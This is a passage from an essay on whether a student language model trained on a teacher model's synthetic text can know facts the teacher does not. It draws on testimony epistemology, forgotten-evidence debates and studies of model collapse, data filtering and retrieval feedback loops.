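The discouraging and encouraging results mostly come from different kinds of chain, which differ most obviously in their number of generations. Gibberish appears after several generations of models that train on each other's output, whereas the gains from rephrasing come from a single step. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of accuracy in a small test with synthetic text only one generation old. But chains on the web may well get longer as model-written pages become more common.

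The teacher's task also differs between studies. A teacher that rephrases a page only has to copy the facts on it, but Le's models had to recall a person's city before they could write it. A fact could therefore be lost in recall, even if the next generation learned everything it trained on.

How often a fact appears affects how well a model learns and recalls it. In Le's experiment, ten generations of copying hardly affected facts about people whom the text mentioned hundreds of times. Real text, whether fresh or retained, can restore only the facts it mentions.

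The Mill Bridge chain has only one teacher and one student, so the most dramatic collapse experiments have little bearing on it. It is otherwise a hard case, because the fact is rare, the teacher writes from memory, and no human text about the bridge is left. The most likely failure is that the teacher doesn't recall the year correctly. Even if the teacher writes the correct year, the student may not learn it from one article, and would then have no belief to assess.

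### What nobody has measured

None of these studies reports how often a student's beliefs are true when it learned them from a teacher's text about obscure subjects. Le's experiment gives the share of correct answers but doesn't separate beliefs from guesses. It also doesn't show how many errors occurred because the teacher wrote the wrong city and how many because the student failed to learn the right one.

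None of these studies used the same set of facts to compare text generated with the source in view and text generated from memory. In the three training experiments that tested factual answers or medical terms, the teacher and student came from the same model family, and the largest model had 3 billion parameters. Larger models may recall rare facts much better, but Bhandari and Lingthep saw a bigger decline in their larger model, so greater size may not solve the problem.

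A suitable experiment could be fairly simple. Researchers could invent several thousand bridges, assign each a random opening year, and vary how many pages mention it. One teacher model would write about the bridges from memory and another with the pages in view. Student models from a different family would then train on what the teachers wrote. For each bridge, the researchers would record the assigned year, the year the teacher wrote, and the student's answer and confidence. They could then change the years on some of the pages, repeat the training, and see whether the students' answers changed to match.

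## Whether a student can know what its teacher does not

Suppose somebody ran the experiment with invented bridges and found that the students gave the right year whenever their teachers had written it. Many philosophers would still ask whether the teachers knew those years. They hold that a hearer can learn something from a speaker only if the speaker knows it. Applied to Mill Bridge, their view leads to a skeptical argument:

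1. A hearer can gain knowledge from testimony only if the speaker has that knowledge.
2. The teacher doesn't know when Mill Bridge opened.
3. The student has only the teacher's word for the date.
4. So the student doesn't know when Mill Bridge opened.

If language models have no beliefs, neither the teacher nor the student can know the date, whatever the truth about testimony. The argument about testimony matters only if the teacher lacks something that the student could have. For example, a small model that rewrites the history page may copy the date without storing anything about the bridge. A teacher that writes from memory may have a belief about the date but get too many similar dates wrong to count as knowing this one.

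### The transmission view

The claim that the speaker must know is half of the transmission view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives both halves, for a speaker A, a hearer B and a proposition p:

- *Necessity.* B can get knowledge of p from A's testimony only if A has that knowledge already.
- *Sufficiency.* If A knows p and B believes it because A said so, then B knows p too, as long as B has no undefeated defeaters for the belief.

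A defeater is information that takes away a belief's justification, such as evidence that the speaker often lies. B's justification is undefeated if B has no defeater for it. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, compare the two halves to getting someone else to pay your bar tab. A friend with money can pay it, but a friend who is also broke can't. Philosophers also defend necessity by comparing testimony with memory, since it seems nobody can remember what they never knew.

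Michael Dummett wrote that if the original source of a fact did not know it, nobody who ultimately got it from that person can know it. Baggio's *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems* distinguishes principles that require only the first source in a chain to know the fact from the strict version, which requires every source in the chain to know it.

The difference matters for Mill Bridge because the first link is the newspaper reporter, who presumably knew when the bridge opened. If only the first link has to know, the student can know the date even though the teacher doesn't. But a teacher that guesses the date is the first link in a new chain, and it doesn't know the date. On the strict version, neither a teacher with unreliable recall nor one that guesses can give the student knowledge of the date.

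### Speakers who pass on what they don't know

Necessity is the claim that a listener can learn something from a speaker only if the speaker knows it. In Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample, a teacher named Stella is a creationist, so she doesn't believe that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She still teaches her fourth-grade class the account she has read in textbooks, and the children believe her. They now seem to know something Stella doesn't, because she can't know what she doesn't believe.

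Peter Graham pointed out that many other people in the chain do know it, so the knowledge has only skipped a link. His point defends the first-link principle but not the strict one. A small rewriting model with the history page in its input resembles Stella, because it can copy the date correctly without believing anything about the bridge. If her pupils can know, so can the student. The comparison works less well for a teacher that writes from memory, because Stella prepared her lesson from reliable books and would have taught something different from different books.

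Graham then changed the example so that no one earlier in the chain knows the fact. Another creationist teacher, Mr. Jones, understands the fossil record well and finds a fossil on a school trip. He correctly works out that an extinct creature lived on that spot millions of years ago, and he tells the children so without believing it himself. If anyone is the first to know this, the children are. Tyler Burge replies that different people in the chain know different pieces, such as what this kind of fossil indicates, and that these pieces together support what the children learn. A teacher model could do something similar if one page gave the year Mill Bridge opened, another gave the year the station opened, and the model wrote that the bridge was older. It could do this even if no person in the chain had ever compared the two.

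In another of Lackey's cases, the speaker believes what she says but lacks justification for it. An eye doctor wrongly tells Persia that her eye drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. She ignores him, sees a badger in the parking lot, and tells her friend Fred about it. The doctor's warning defeats her justification, so she doesn't know there was a badger. Fred hasn't heard the warning and has good reason to trust her, and Lackey thinks he does know. Similarly, a teacher might have trained on a forum post that falsely accused the history website of inventing its dates. If the teacher still writes "1874" without mentioning the accusation, the student could be in Fred's position.

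Lackey describes a speaker, Bertha, whose brain damage makes her mistake one animal for another and also lie about what she thinks she saw. The two faults cancel out almost every time. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse but reports a deer. Lackey argues that Bertha's hearers can gain knowledge because her statements are reliable, even though her beliefs are false. The same reasoning applies to the case in which a teacher swapped the last two digits of the year and a second model swapped them back. If each model did so only once, the student got the right date by luck. But if both models always did it, the student would get every bridge's date right, and by Lackey's standard it could know those dates.

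Sanford Goldberg offers a case in which the speaker's belief could easily have been false. Every morning Frank pours away his leftover milk and puts the empty carton back in the fridge. His guest Mary sees the carton and tells her son Sonny that there is milk. There happens to be some, because Frank forgot to pour it away, but Mary could easily have been wrong. Frank is in the kitchen, though, and would have corrected her if the carton had been empty. Goldberg concludes that Sonny's belief is safe and that Sonny can know there is milk, although Mary didn't know when she spoke. (Graham and Bachman add that Frank's silence may give Mary knowledge as well, a moment later.)

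Elizabeth Fricker and Paul Faulkner respond to such cases by arguing that relying on a speaker involves believing that the speaker knows. If the speaker doesn't know, the hearer's belief rests on a falsehood, so it isn't knowledge. This reply is weak when applied to the student, which may have no beliefs about its teacher, since the article usually contains no sign that a model wrote it.

Other defenders weaken the necessity claim and require only that the speaker be in a position to know. Stella meets that condition because she has all the evidence she needs. The rewriting model arguably meets it too, because it has the page in front of it, but a teacher with poor recall does not. Graham and Bachman note that the weaker principles still have trouble with some cases, including Bertha's.

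### A student that can't refuse

A speaker's knowledge may also not be enough to give the hearer knowledge. In one example, Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes anything Kevin tells him. Kevin knows that he is moving to Brooklyn and tells Quinn so. Lackey argues that Quinn doesn't come to know it, because he would have believed Kevin even with massive evidence that Kevin was lying.

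A student model seems to have the same fault. The training algorithm makes every text in the corpus more probable, and the student can't reject any of them. If this puts it in Quinn's position, even a teacher that knew the date couldn't pass on that knowledge, so the skeptic wouldn't need to prove that the teacher was ignorant.

However, the student does respond to contrary evidence, though crudely. If its training data had also included a thousand articles that dated Mill Bridge to 1847, it would most likely have answered "1847", whereas Quinn would have gone on believing Kevin. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained were also less consistent in accepting claims that contradicted basic knowledge. The student mostly can't give a careful article more weight than an equally plausible careless one. The models that accepted both an old fact and its replacement, in the experiment by Davidson,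 Surina and Gulcehre, are more like Quinn.

It is also doubtful that Quinn refutes sufficiency. Defenders of the principle already exclude hearers who accept testimony irrationally, and Graham and Bachman suggest that this exception covers a compulsive believer. Some philosophers also require hearers to watch for reasons to doubt what they are told, which a student could hardly do during training.

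Other failures come from the speaker. In a case of Fred Dretske's, George can always recognize a Medoc, which is a Bordeaux wine, so he knows he drank a Bordeaux at last night's party. But he also thinks Chianti comes from Bordeaux, so he would have told his friend he drank a Bordeaux even if the host had served Chianti. The friend therefore can't learn from him which of the two it was. A teacher might similarly have the right dates for railway bridges but give every canal bridge the date of the nearest railway bridge. It could know when Mill Bridge opened and still be a poor teacher of opening dates, at least for a student that couldn't tell the two kinds of bridge apart.

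### Whether training on an article is testimony

In the skeptical argument, the article counts as testimony, but philosophers disagree about what testimony involves. On the assurance view, a speaker who tells someone something gives a kind of guarantee, which partly justifies the hearer's belief. The speaker must intend to give the hearer a reason for belief, and the hearer must recognize that intention. This does not happen in training. The teacher wrote the article because a developer prompted it to, and even if it intended to inform the student, the student has no way to recognize that intention.

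In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) make a related argument about machines in general, that their "assertions" can justify beliefs only where at least one person accepts responsibility for them. If a town council published the teacher's article and vouched for it, there might be such a person. It is harder to find anyone who vouches for a single date in a file of several trillion generated tokens, most of which nobody has read.

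Lackey objects to the assurance view on the grounds that a guarantee seems to make no difference to what people know. Suppose a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. The friend has guaranteed nothing to Evelyn, but if Evelyn is as good a judge of testimony as you are and has the same background information, it is hard to see why your belief should be better justified than hers. Another objection is that the view demands too much of hearers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, most children can't recognize such complicated intentions until they are about five or six, yet much younger children learn from what their parents tell them. If these objections succeed, a student loses nothing by not receiving the guarantee.

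Lackey's emphasis on statements, as in Bertha's case, makes it easier for the student to count as knowing. If the teacher's statements are reliable, it no longer matters much what the teacher intends, or whether it intends anything. This emphasis alone doesn't show that the student knows the date, because a teacher that recalls dates badly makes unreliable statements.

The teacher may be more like an instrument than a speaker. People can learn the temperature from a thermometer even though the thermometer doesn't know it. Some defenders of the transmission view sometimes treat human speakers the same way. On their view, someone who has noticed that a speaker's reports match the facts can use those reports as signs, much as they might use an animal's behavior to predict the weather. The requirement that the speaker know what they report doesn't apply in such cases.

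If the teacher is an instrument, the skeptical argument fails. But on this account, a person who uses a sign must have found out that it is reliable, and the student has never checked an article against a bridge. Graham and Lackey deny that hearers in their cases are using speakers as signs. A child in Stella's class could have the same thoughts as a child in another class whose teacher believes in evolution. The second child is clearly just trusting the teacher, so the first must be too. By the same reasoning, two identical students would rely on their teachers in the same way, even if only one teacher knew the date.

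The teacher can also be compared to the printer of a book. A book knows nothing, but people learn from it because its author knew something and the printer reproduced it. The comparison fits source-in-view generation well, where the author of the history page is the speaker and the teacher is the printer. It does not fit when the teacher writes from memory, because no earlier author wrote the article's sentences.

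People who study what humans can learn from language models disagree about whether to call a model's output testimony. In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) concludes that a model can sometimes be a credible expert but not a credible ordinary testifier. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* defends the phrase "AI testimony" against a proposal to replace it with "quasi-testimony".

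Much of this dispute would matter less if there were more than one way to learn from what others say. In *The Transmission of Knowledge*, Greco argues that only some of the knowledge people get from testimony is transmitted. When a teacher points to a map and says that the United States is in North America, the pupils can take over what the teacher knows. But a customer who hears from a used-car salesman that a car has never been in an accident needs some evidence that the salesman is honest. Knowledge can be transmitted only if the speaker has it, but a hearer with enough evidence might learn the fact in another way. On Greco's view, the skeptical argument shows at most that the student's knowledge wasn't transmitted.

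### Learning from a mistaken teacher

Baggio treats necessity as one of several *counter-closure* principles. The version for inference is that if a person knows q, and believes it solely on the basis of a competent inference from p, then they know p. Ordinary closure principles go the other way, from knowledge of the premise to knowledge of the conclusion. Both versions of counter-closure rest on the idea that inference and testimony only pass knowledge along, so the knowledge must already be there at the source.

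Ted Warfield's watch example is a problem for the version about inference. A man with a 7 p.m. meeting looks at his watch, believes that it is exactly 2:58, and concludes that he isn't late. It is really 2:57, so his premise is false, but surely he knows that he isn't late. Baggio explains that if the man discovered the error, he could still reach the same conclusion from the belief that it is about 2:58. In contrast, someone who infers that a classmate owns a Ford from the false belief that Nogot owns one has no such belief to fall back on, even if another classmate does own a Ford.

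A student could be in either position. Suppose the teacher has a good record of the opening of Mill Bridge but slips and writes "1873", and the student infers that the bridge was standing in 1900. The student doesn't know the opening year, because the year it has is wrong, but it could still know that the bridge was standing in 1900, since "about 1873" is true, well supported and leads to the same conclusion. If the teacher instead made up "1873" and happened to come close, "about 1873" has no more support than the exact year, and the case is like that of the Ford.

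So a mistaken teacher can give a student knowledge, but only of something less exact than the teacher's mistake. Philosophers also haven't settled whether the principle about inference is false. Federico Luzzi's *Counter-Closure* (2010) describes a case that requires us to give up the principle, accept a new kind of Gettier case, or reject a popular account of many familiar ones.

Baggio's example of testimony is a case much like Stella's, in which a science teacher privately denies climate change. Baggio's central thesis is that a source without the relevant mental states can still produce knowledge in others. Baggio has human users of AI in mind, and the thesis extends to a student model only if the student can know things.

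### Checking the teacher's text

If somebody checked the text before training, a student isn't relying on its teacher alone. Charlie Pelling describes a territorial farmer who hears a rustle in the bushes and shouts, "Randy, you're trespassing on my land." The farmer has jumped to a conclusion, since an animal could easily have made the noise. But Randy is there, and he would probably have been too far away to hear the shout if he weren't on the farmer's land. Pelling argues that Randy therefore learns from the farmer that he is trespassing, even though the farmer doesn't know it. Filtering training data can play the same role as distance in this example, by making it unlikely that a false statement reaches the student.

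Suppose the newspaper had survived a little longer. The teacher guesses "1874", and the developer discards any article with a date that contradicts the newspaper. If Mill Bridge had opened in 1876, the newspaper would have printed that year, the developer would have discarded the article, and the student would never have learned "1874" from it. So the student passes Nozick's sensitivity test, which it would have failed without the filter. The opening also becomes a cause of the student's answer, because it helped keep the article in the training data, even though it didn't cause the teacher to write "1874".

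This seems to be a clear case where a student could know something its teacher doesn't. A defender of the transmission view can accept this and say that the knowledge came from the reporter and the teacher supplied only the wording.

In mathematics, a proof checker can replace the newspaper. This program accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules, so it doesn't matter how much the teacher guessed. The theorem may be new, in which case no earlier link knew it. That challenges even the first-link principle, unless knowing how the checker works is enough. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, though, which may be a bad translation of the English one. Running a program is a weaker check, because code can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. Checking against a document works only if its author was right. If the history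 page had given 1847, a filter based on it would have kept that wrong date and removed the correct one.

In 2024 Yunzhen Feng, Elvis Dohmatob and others trained models on generated data for two tasks, calculating the eigenvalues of matrices and summarizing news. Training on the unchecked data led to model collapse, but selecting the data with a checker, even an imperfect one, could prevent it.

How much a filter improves the data depends on how well it separates true statements from false ones. Suppose a proportion r of the teacher's statements are true, and the filter keeps a share a of the true ones and a share b of the false ones. The proportion that are true after filtering is

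ra / [ra + (1 − r)b]

If a teacher is right about 76 of 100 rare matters, a filter that keeps 95 per cent of its correct outputs and 5 per cent of its incorrect ones raises the proportion of correct outputs to 98 per cent. A filter that keeps the same percentage of both only makes the dataset smaller.

The filter could instead use the teacher's own internal states. A probe might distinguish the teacher's activations when it recalls a date from those when it invents one. This would help the student, because the article alone doesn't show which dates the teacher recalled. But a probe is unlikely to catch a mistake that the teacher learned from a bad page, because the teacher may well represent that mistake the same way it represents truths. Slocum and colleagues' probes classified most implanted falsehoods as true. Suppose the teacher invented 12 of the 24 false statements and learned the other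 12 from mistaken pages. If the probe keeps 95 per cent of the true statements, 5 per cent of the inventions and 95 per cent of the learned mistakes, the proportion of kept statements that are true rises only to 86 per cent. An independent record could catch both kinds of error.

### What happened when a model filtered itself

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman, Ravichander and colleagues, 2025) compared these two kinds of filter on three models with about 7 billion parameters each and three subjects: biographies, plots of books and films, and medical terms. Each model wrote ten texts about every training topic. The researchers split the texts into single claims, filtered the claims, merged the remaining ones into new texts, and trained the model that had written the originals on them. The external filter kept claims that a Wikipedia text supported. The internal filter was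 a probe that predicted from the model's activations whether a claim had such support. The researchers kept the training texts about equally long, because length affects accuracy.

They then asked the models about new topics and checked the answers against Wikipedia. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct on biographies.

| Further training | Claims with support | Claims per answer | Refusals |
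|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Own text, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own text, external filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own text, internal filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The internal filter beat the external one for every model and subject, by 0.1 to about 8 percentage points, although it let more unsupported claims into the training text. This looks like evidence that a student needs no connection to the facts beyond its teacher's.

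This result doesn't show that a student can know what its teacher does not, for two reasons. The researchers trained the probes on labels from the external filter, so Wikipedia still influenced which claims the internal filter kept. More importantly, the test topics didn't appear in the training texts. A model could hardly do better on them by learning the facts in those texts, so it must have changed which claims it was willing to make. Newman and colleagues suggest that training on unfamiliar facts encourages a model to make claims about things it doesn't know. Consistent with this, the internal filter's advantage was generally largest for the topics people had written about least.

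Greater caution can't give a student the date of Mill Bridge, but a more cautious teacher could still help. If the teacher leaves out dates it can't recall, it will write fewer false ones for the student to learn.

### Students that outperform their teachers

In Newman and colleagues' experiment, the teacher was Mistral before further training and the student was Mistral after it. The student scored better, but it was right more often because it made far fewer claims, not because it had learned more about the people. The original model made about 63 claims per biography, roughly 19 of them supported. After training with the internal filter, it made between 10 and 11, roughly 8 of them supported.

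In earlier examples, students gained more than caution. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a far weaker model, at about the level of GPT-2. The student made fewer mistakes than its teacher and correctly answered some questions that the teacher would have got wrong. The usual explanation is that GPT-4 already had the relevant abilities from its original training and the weak model's answers mainly showed it which task to do. A student can't already know the date of Mill Bridge in this way if only one article mentions it.

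In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players below a fixed rating. When it nearly always chose its most probable move, it could sometimes play better than anyone in its training data. The most probable move is a kind of majority vote, which can filter out individual players' mistakes because different players make different ones.

This could happen with dates too. Suppose a teacher writes 100 articles about Mill Bridge, picking the year at random from its own probabilities each time, and 60 of them give the correct year, 1874. A student that always gives the most probable year will be right more often than the articles, but no more often than the teacher would be if it did the same.

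A student can also outperform its teacher by having better background information, as in Graham's story of the twins Judy and Trudy. Susan sees Judy knock over a statue in a library and tells Bill that Judy did it. Susan has never heard of Trudy and would have mistaken her for Judy, so she doesn't know that it was Judy. But Bill was watching Trudy in another part of the library when he heard the crash. He can rule Trudy out, so he learns from Susan that it was Judy, even though Susan doesn't know this.

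A neighboring town might also have a Mill Bridge, which the teacher could easily confuse with this one. If the student's training data include a book that dates the other bridge to 1921, then "1874" can't be the other bridge's date. The student would have the information to rule out a mistake that the teacher couldn't. It would still have to connect the article with the book, and the models that accepted two dates for the same fact suggest that training alone may not make that connection.

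## What is lost when the source is lost

A student model can sometimes use other things it has learned to rule out its teacher's mistakes, but it can't go back to the newspaper and look. This might be so in any of three situations:

- *The student can't name the source.* The newspaper is in an archive and the history page is still online, but nothing in the student's weights connects the date with either of them.
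- *The source no longer exists.* This is the Mill Bridge example as given, in which the last copy of the newspaper is lost.
- *There never was a source.* The teacher guessed "1874", so no human report lies behind the student's answer, even if somebody once wrote one.

If the three articles are identical, the three students are identical too. If a user asks where the date comes from, each may cite the same local newspaper. If the archive still exists, the user can look up the report. In the other two situations, the user finds nothing and can't tell from that whether the newspaper was lost or had no part in the answer.

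The reference itself is weak evidence. Reynolds predicts that training on text will preserve general patterns of writing more consistently than particulars such as quotations, identifiers and author lists. A student model could therefore have learned what a reference to a Victorian newspaper looks like but not which newspaper reported the opening.

### Sally and the broccoli

People also forget their sources, and philosophers call the difficulty this raises the problem of forgotten evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory*, Gilbert Harman is usually credited with developing the problem in 1986, though George Pappas discussed a more general version in 1980.

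The best-known example comes from Goldman (1999), and *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence* (Sakuragi, 2024) quotes it at length. Sally read about the health benefits of broccoli in the science section of the *New York Times*. A year later she still believes that broccoli is good for her, but she can't recall where she learned it and has come across no other evidence either way. Goldman says that her belief is still justified and, if true, is knowledge. He had said much the same about Lincoln's birth year, but he uses Sally's case to argue against internalism, because nothing in her present state of mind seems to justify her belief.

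In a second version, Sally got the belief from the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. Again, she has forgotten the source and assumes that she learned most of what she remembers in a respectable way. Goldman denies that she is justified in this version. If he is right about both cases, her justification depends on a fact about her past that she can no longer recall.

Preservationists can say simply that only the first Sally had a justified belief to keep. Frise (2016) states their view in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory* as the claim that a belief that was justified when formed and has been kept in memory is still justified unless something defeats it.

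Internalists have to find the justification in Sally's present state. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman suggest that it could come from her recollection, which is vivid and accompanied by a feeling of confidence, or from other evidence she probably has by now, since it is common knowledge that broccoli is healthy. Sakuragi replies that the second suggestion covers too few cases, because people forget their original evidence for most of what they know, and much of that is less widely known than the health benefits of broccoli. The year a small town's bridge opened is one example.

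The *Enquirer* reader's recollection is just as vivid, which is a problem for the first suggestion. Some internalists accept that she is justified too. Feldman and Matthew McGrath argue that once she has forgotten her reason for doubt, it would be unreasonable for her to drop the belief or suspend judgment, so her only remaining option is to keep believing. Others object that forgetting a reason for doubt should not make a belief justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* quotes Alexander Jackson's summary of their view, "garbage in, garbage out".

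Sakuragi tries to separate the two Sallys without appealing to their pasts. Keeping a belief takes a set of dispositions, and someone who loses every ground for a belief usually loses the belief too. If the Sally who had good evidence still holds her belief, she has probably also kept some of the dispositions that went with that evidence, and these can still support the belief. The Sally who read the *Enquirer* would have different dispositions, so the two are less alike than Goldman's description implies.

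That view is plausible for people, but it can't distinguish between two identical students, one whose teacher remembered the date and one whose teacher guessed it, because the students have the same dispositions. Anyone who thinks only one student is justified has to look at how the article was produced.

### Forgetting that happens between two systems

The Mill Bridge chain loses two sources in different ways. The student trained on the article but can't say which article it was, much as Sally forgot the newspaper she had read. The teacher trained on the history page and then wrote about the bridge without mentioning the page, so the student, unlike Sally, never saw the source at all.

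Barnett points out in *Internalism, Stored Beliefs, and Forgotten Evidence* that internalists agree about testimony but split over memory. Some, whom he calls diachronic internalists, count a person's past mental states, so they can say that Sally's reading of the *Times* still supports her belief. No internalist counts another person's evidence in the same way. Even a diachronic internalist could therefore count only the article as the student's evidence, and the evidence of the reporter and the website volunteer would have no bearing on whether the student is justified.

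Barnett thinks a hearer can be justified without that evidence. In his example, Al is a crank, but Tamron has every reason to think he is an expert meteorologist, and she believes him when he forecasts rain. She has no reason to disbelieve him, and suspending judgment would be mere stubbornness, so believing him is rational. Barnett grants that her belief isn't a candidate for knowledge even if it does rain. An internalist could say the same of a student whose teacher guessed. But the student's case is weaker, because Tamron had reasons to trust Al, and the student has only an article that reads like other articles.

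Preservationism, at least as Frise states it, doesn't cover this case either, because it concerns one believer who keeps a belief. To argue that the reporter's justification passes to the student, a preservationist would also need some version of the transmission view.

Some philosophers treat memory as a kind of testimony, so that remembering is like reading one's own diary. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Barnett's objection to this view. Suppose a woman remembers two beliefs but has forgotten her reasons for both, and her reasons for one were much better. If she read the two claims in a diary, she would have no grounds for trusting one more than the other. Yet it seems wrong that merely remembering them leaves them equally justified.

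A student trained on a teacher's article is in the position of the diary's reader. Suppose the teacher gave "1874" a probability of 0.90 for Mill Bridge and gave its best guess for a nearby footbridge a probability of 0.35. If the article states both years flatly, the student can't tell which one had the higher probability. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities would keep that difference, which makes this kind of distillation somewhat like memory.

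There is also a reason not to give the boundary between systems too much weight. Epistemic conservatism holds that having believed something gives a person some reason to go on believing it. Frise objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that a demon could create Vic, a mental duplicate of a man called Ric. Vic has all of Ric's beliefs but no past, so conservatism gives him no support for them at the first moment of his existence and some support at the next. Developers do something similar whenever they copy a model's weights to a new server, and it would be very odd if the copy knew less than the original until it had been running for a second. So if a model's history matters to what it knows, a copy must be able to share that history.

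### A correction that never reaches the student

An externalist can say that the student knows when Mill Bridge opened even if the student can't name the newspaper. Losing the source is still a disadvantage on this view, most obviously when the source turns out to be wrong.

Suppose that in 1900 the newspaper retracts the date, explaining that it had confused two bridges and that Mill Bridge opened in 1876. The website volunteer finds the old report but misses the retraction, and everything else happens as before. If the retraction is right, the student's belief is false, so it isn't knowledge on any theory.

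The case is harder if the retraction is itself a mistake and the bridge did open in 1874. The opening still caused the student's answer through an unbroken chain. A townsman who read the retraction and kept saying "1874" would have a defeater, a reason to doubt his answer, so he wouldn't know when the bridge opened. The student has no defeater because the retraction isn't in its training data. Can a retraction it never encountered still keep it from knowing?

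Harman described a similar case in the 1970s. A woman reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated. Officials then broadcast a false denial, which nearly everyone hears except her. Harman thought she doesn't know about the assassination, because she lacks evidence that those around her have. Intuitions about this seem to depend on how widely the contrary evidence has spread. If the retraction appeared in one issue that nobody read, it is hard to see how it could affect what the student knows. If every other book about the town gave 1876, the student would be right only because it happened to train on the one text that still gave the original date, and that looks like luck.

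If a retraction names the bridge, a developer could still train a later version of the student on the new date. Even that may work badly, since the models that Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre retrained went on accepting the old answers. A retraction that names only the newspaper is much harder to use. Suppose the student has learned 1,000 dates, 50 of which came from this newspaper's reports of openings. The editor admits that 20 of those 50 were wrong but can't say which. If the student had a record of where each date came from, it could lower its confidence in those 50 to 60 per cent and leave the others alone. Without one, the most it can do is spread the doubt over all 1,000 dates. If the other 950 are right, that means lowering its confidence by only 2 percentage points, so it would still be about 98 per cent confident of each of the newspaper's dates, which have a 40 per cent chance of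 being wrong.

Such cases raise a puzzle for preservationists, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also takes from Frise. If someone learns that her forgotten evidence was bad, her belief seems either to keep a justification from discredited evidence or to lose it because of news she has no reason to connect with the belief. A reliabilist can avoid the puzzle, because the newspaper was just as unreliable before the editor admitted it. The admission gave everyone a chance to find this out, but a student that can't connect its date with the newspaper can't make use of the admission.

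### Inherited correction and live correction

This distinction is the main subject of Reynolds's *Grounding Without Corrective Control*. Reynolds calls an answer answerable to a fact to the extent that a mismatch between them can affect whether a system produces, accepts or withdraws the answer. Reynolds calls this system an arrangement, which includes the model and any records, tools, checkers and human reviewers used for the task.

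A model's answer can inherit its answerability to the facts from corrections that people made long ago. If the newspaper's editor checked the reporter's copy against the railway company's notice and changed "1873" to "1874", the student's answer still benefits. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. A model doesn't gain it just by training on text that descends from human writing. Propagandists also correct their text, but they do it to please an audience or a party, and a model trained on propaganda inherits those corrections instead of ones made to get the facts right.

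Live answerability requires a way for a new mismatch to change the answer now. Once training has finished, the student has no such way of its own. An arrangement can fix new errors only if it has what Reynolds calls corrective control, which has five conditions. Take the version of the example where the 1900 retraction is right, and suppose somebody gives the student a search tool and a copy of the retraction turns up online.

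- *Target access.* Evidence about the opening has to reach the arrangement, for example because the search finds the retraction.
- *Detectability.* The arrangement has to register that 1876 conflicts with 1874.
- *Independence.* The evidence mustn't simply repeat the error that it is there to correct, as a page copied from the teacher's article would.
- *Attribution.* The conflict has to be specific enough to act on, so a general warning about old newspapers wouldn't do.
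- *Effective uptake.* The arrangement has to be able to change the answer for the better while it still matters.

In Reynolds's example, a separate monitor correctly reports when a thermometer has drifted, but the staff ignore every alert. The first four conditions hold, but the readings never improve. Uptake can also be very brief. If a user shows the student a clipping of the retraction, the student may answer "1876" for the rest of the conversation but give the next user "1874", because its weights haven't changed.

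Reynolds proposes several experiments to find out whether these distinctions predict anything. One tests each of two aids, access to records and a measuring tool, on two kinds of medical question. Some questions ask what published guidelines recommend, and others depend on a current measurement of a particular patient. Access to records should mainly help with the first kind, and the measuring tool with the second. If access to records helped equally with both, that would count against the account.

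Another compares two equally accurate checkers with the same information. One comes from the same family of models as the system it checks, and the other was trained separately. Reynolds predicts that whichever checker repeats fewer of the system's errors will correct more of them.

The proposal closest to the Mill Bridge case compares a frozen copy of a record with a live connection to it. Researchers would update the record in some trials and not in others. The answers should change after an update only when the connection is live. Reynolds admits that a much simpler theory, on which systems do better with more current information, predicts the same result. The more demanding test is whether the full account, using a description fixed in advance, can predict the results of new combinations of aids and tasks better than a theory based only on what information the system has. Reynolds has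 no results from real systems yet. The simulated data in the paper's supplement are for checking the method of comparison.

The student may still know the date despite all this. An explorer who has been out of contact for a year still knows what she knew when she left, so long as it is still true, and the year a bridge opened can't change. But the student lacks protection against errors that somebody discovers later, which matters most for a model that people use for years.

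### Counting witnesses without knowing who they are

Suppose a student model trains on 100 articles that all date Mill Bridge to 1874. The articles are strong evidence for the date if 100 people wrote them, each using a different record, but they count as only one piece of evidence if a single teacher model wrote them all. A historian could tell which by comparing the articles' sources. If the articles cite none, nobody can tell from the text, and the student has even less chance of doing so during training.

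A user who asks two chatbots the same question has the same difficulty. What matters is how often the second repeats the first one's mistakes. Suppose the first is right about 80 per cent of obscure dates, and that when it is right the second agrees with it 90 per cent of the time. Let o be the probability that the second gives the same wrong date when the first is wrong. When they agree, the probability that they are right is

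(0.8 × 0.9) / [(0.8 × 0.9) + 0.2 × o]

If o is 0.05, this comes to 98.6 per cent. If they share a teacher and o is 0.6, it comes to 85.7 per cent, little better than asking the first model alone. Reynolds recommends measuring this overlap directly, because whether models belong to the same family doesn't determine whether they share errors. The user can't measure it for Mill Bridge, because that would require a set of comparable dates with known answers.

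Search tools should help with this, but they can also make one model's output look like several independent sources. Druck and Smith, two researchers at the company Graphite, had models from three families answer questions using web pages as references (*RAG Collapse*, 2026). In one version of the experiment, they had the model expand one of its own answers into an online article, replaced one of the original pages with that article, and asked the question again. They repeated this for up to 20 rounds. Across all versions, they ran 1,528 simulations on 1,019 questions, and 79.6 per cent of the simulations ended with the model giving essentially the same answer every time.

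One question was who the best streamers on Twitch are. At first the model gave varied lists, with xQc in half of its answers. After five rounds he was in all of them, and others it had often named at the start had disappeared. A single article based on the model's own answer could be enough to cause this, because the models cited such articles more often than the original pages, even after Druck and Smith controlled for quality. When the researchers added no such articles, the answers stayed varied.

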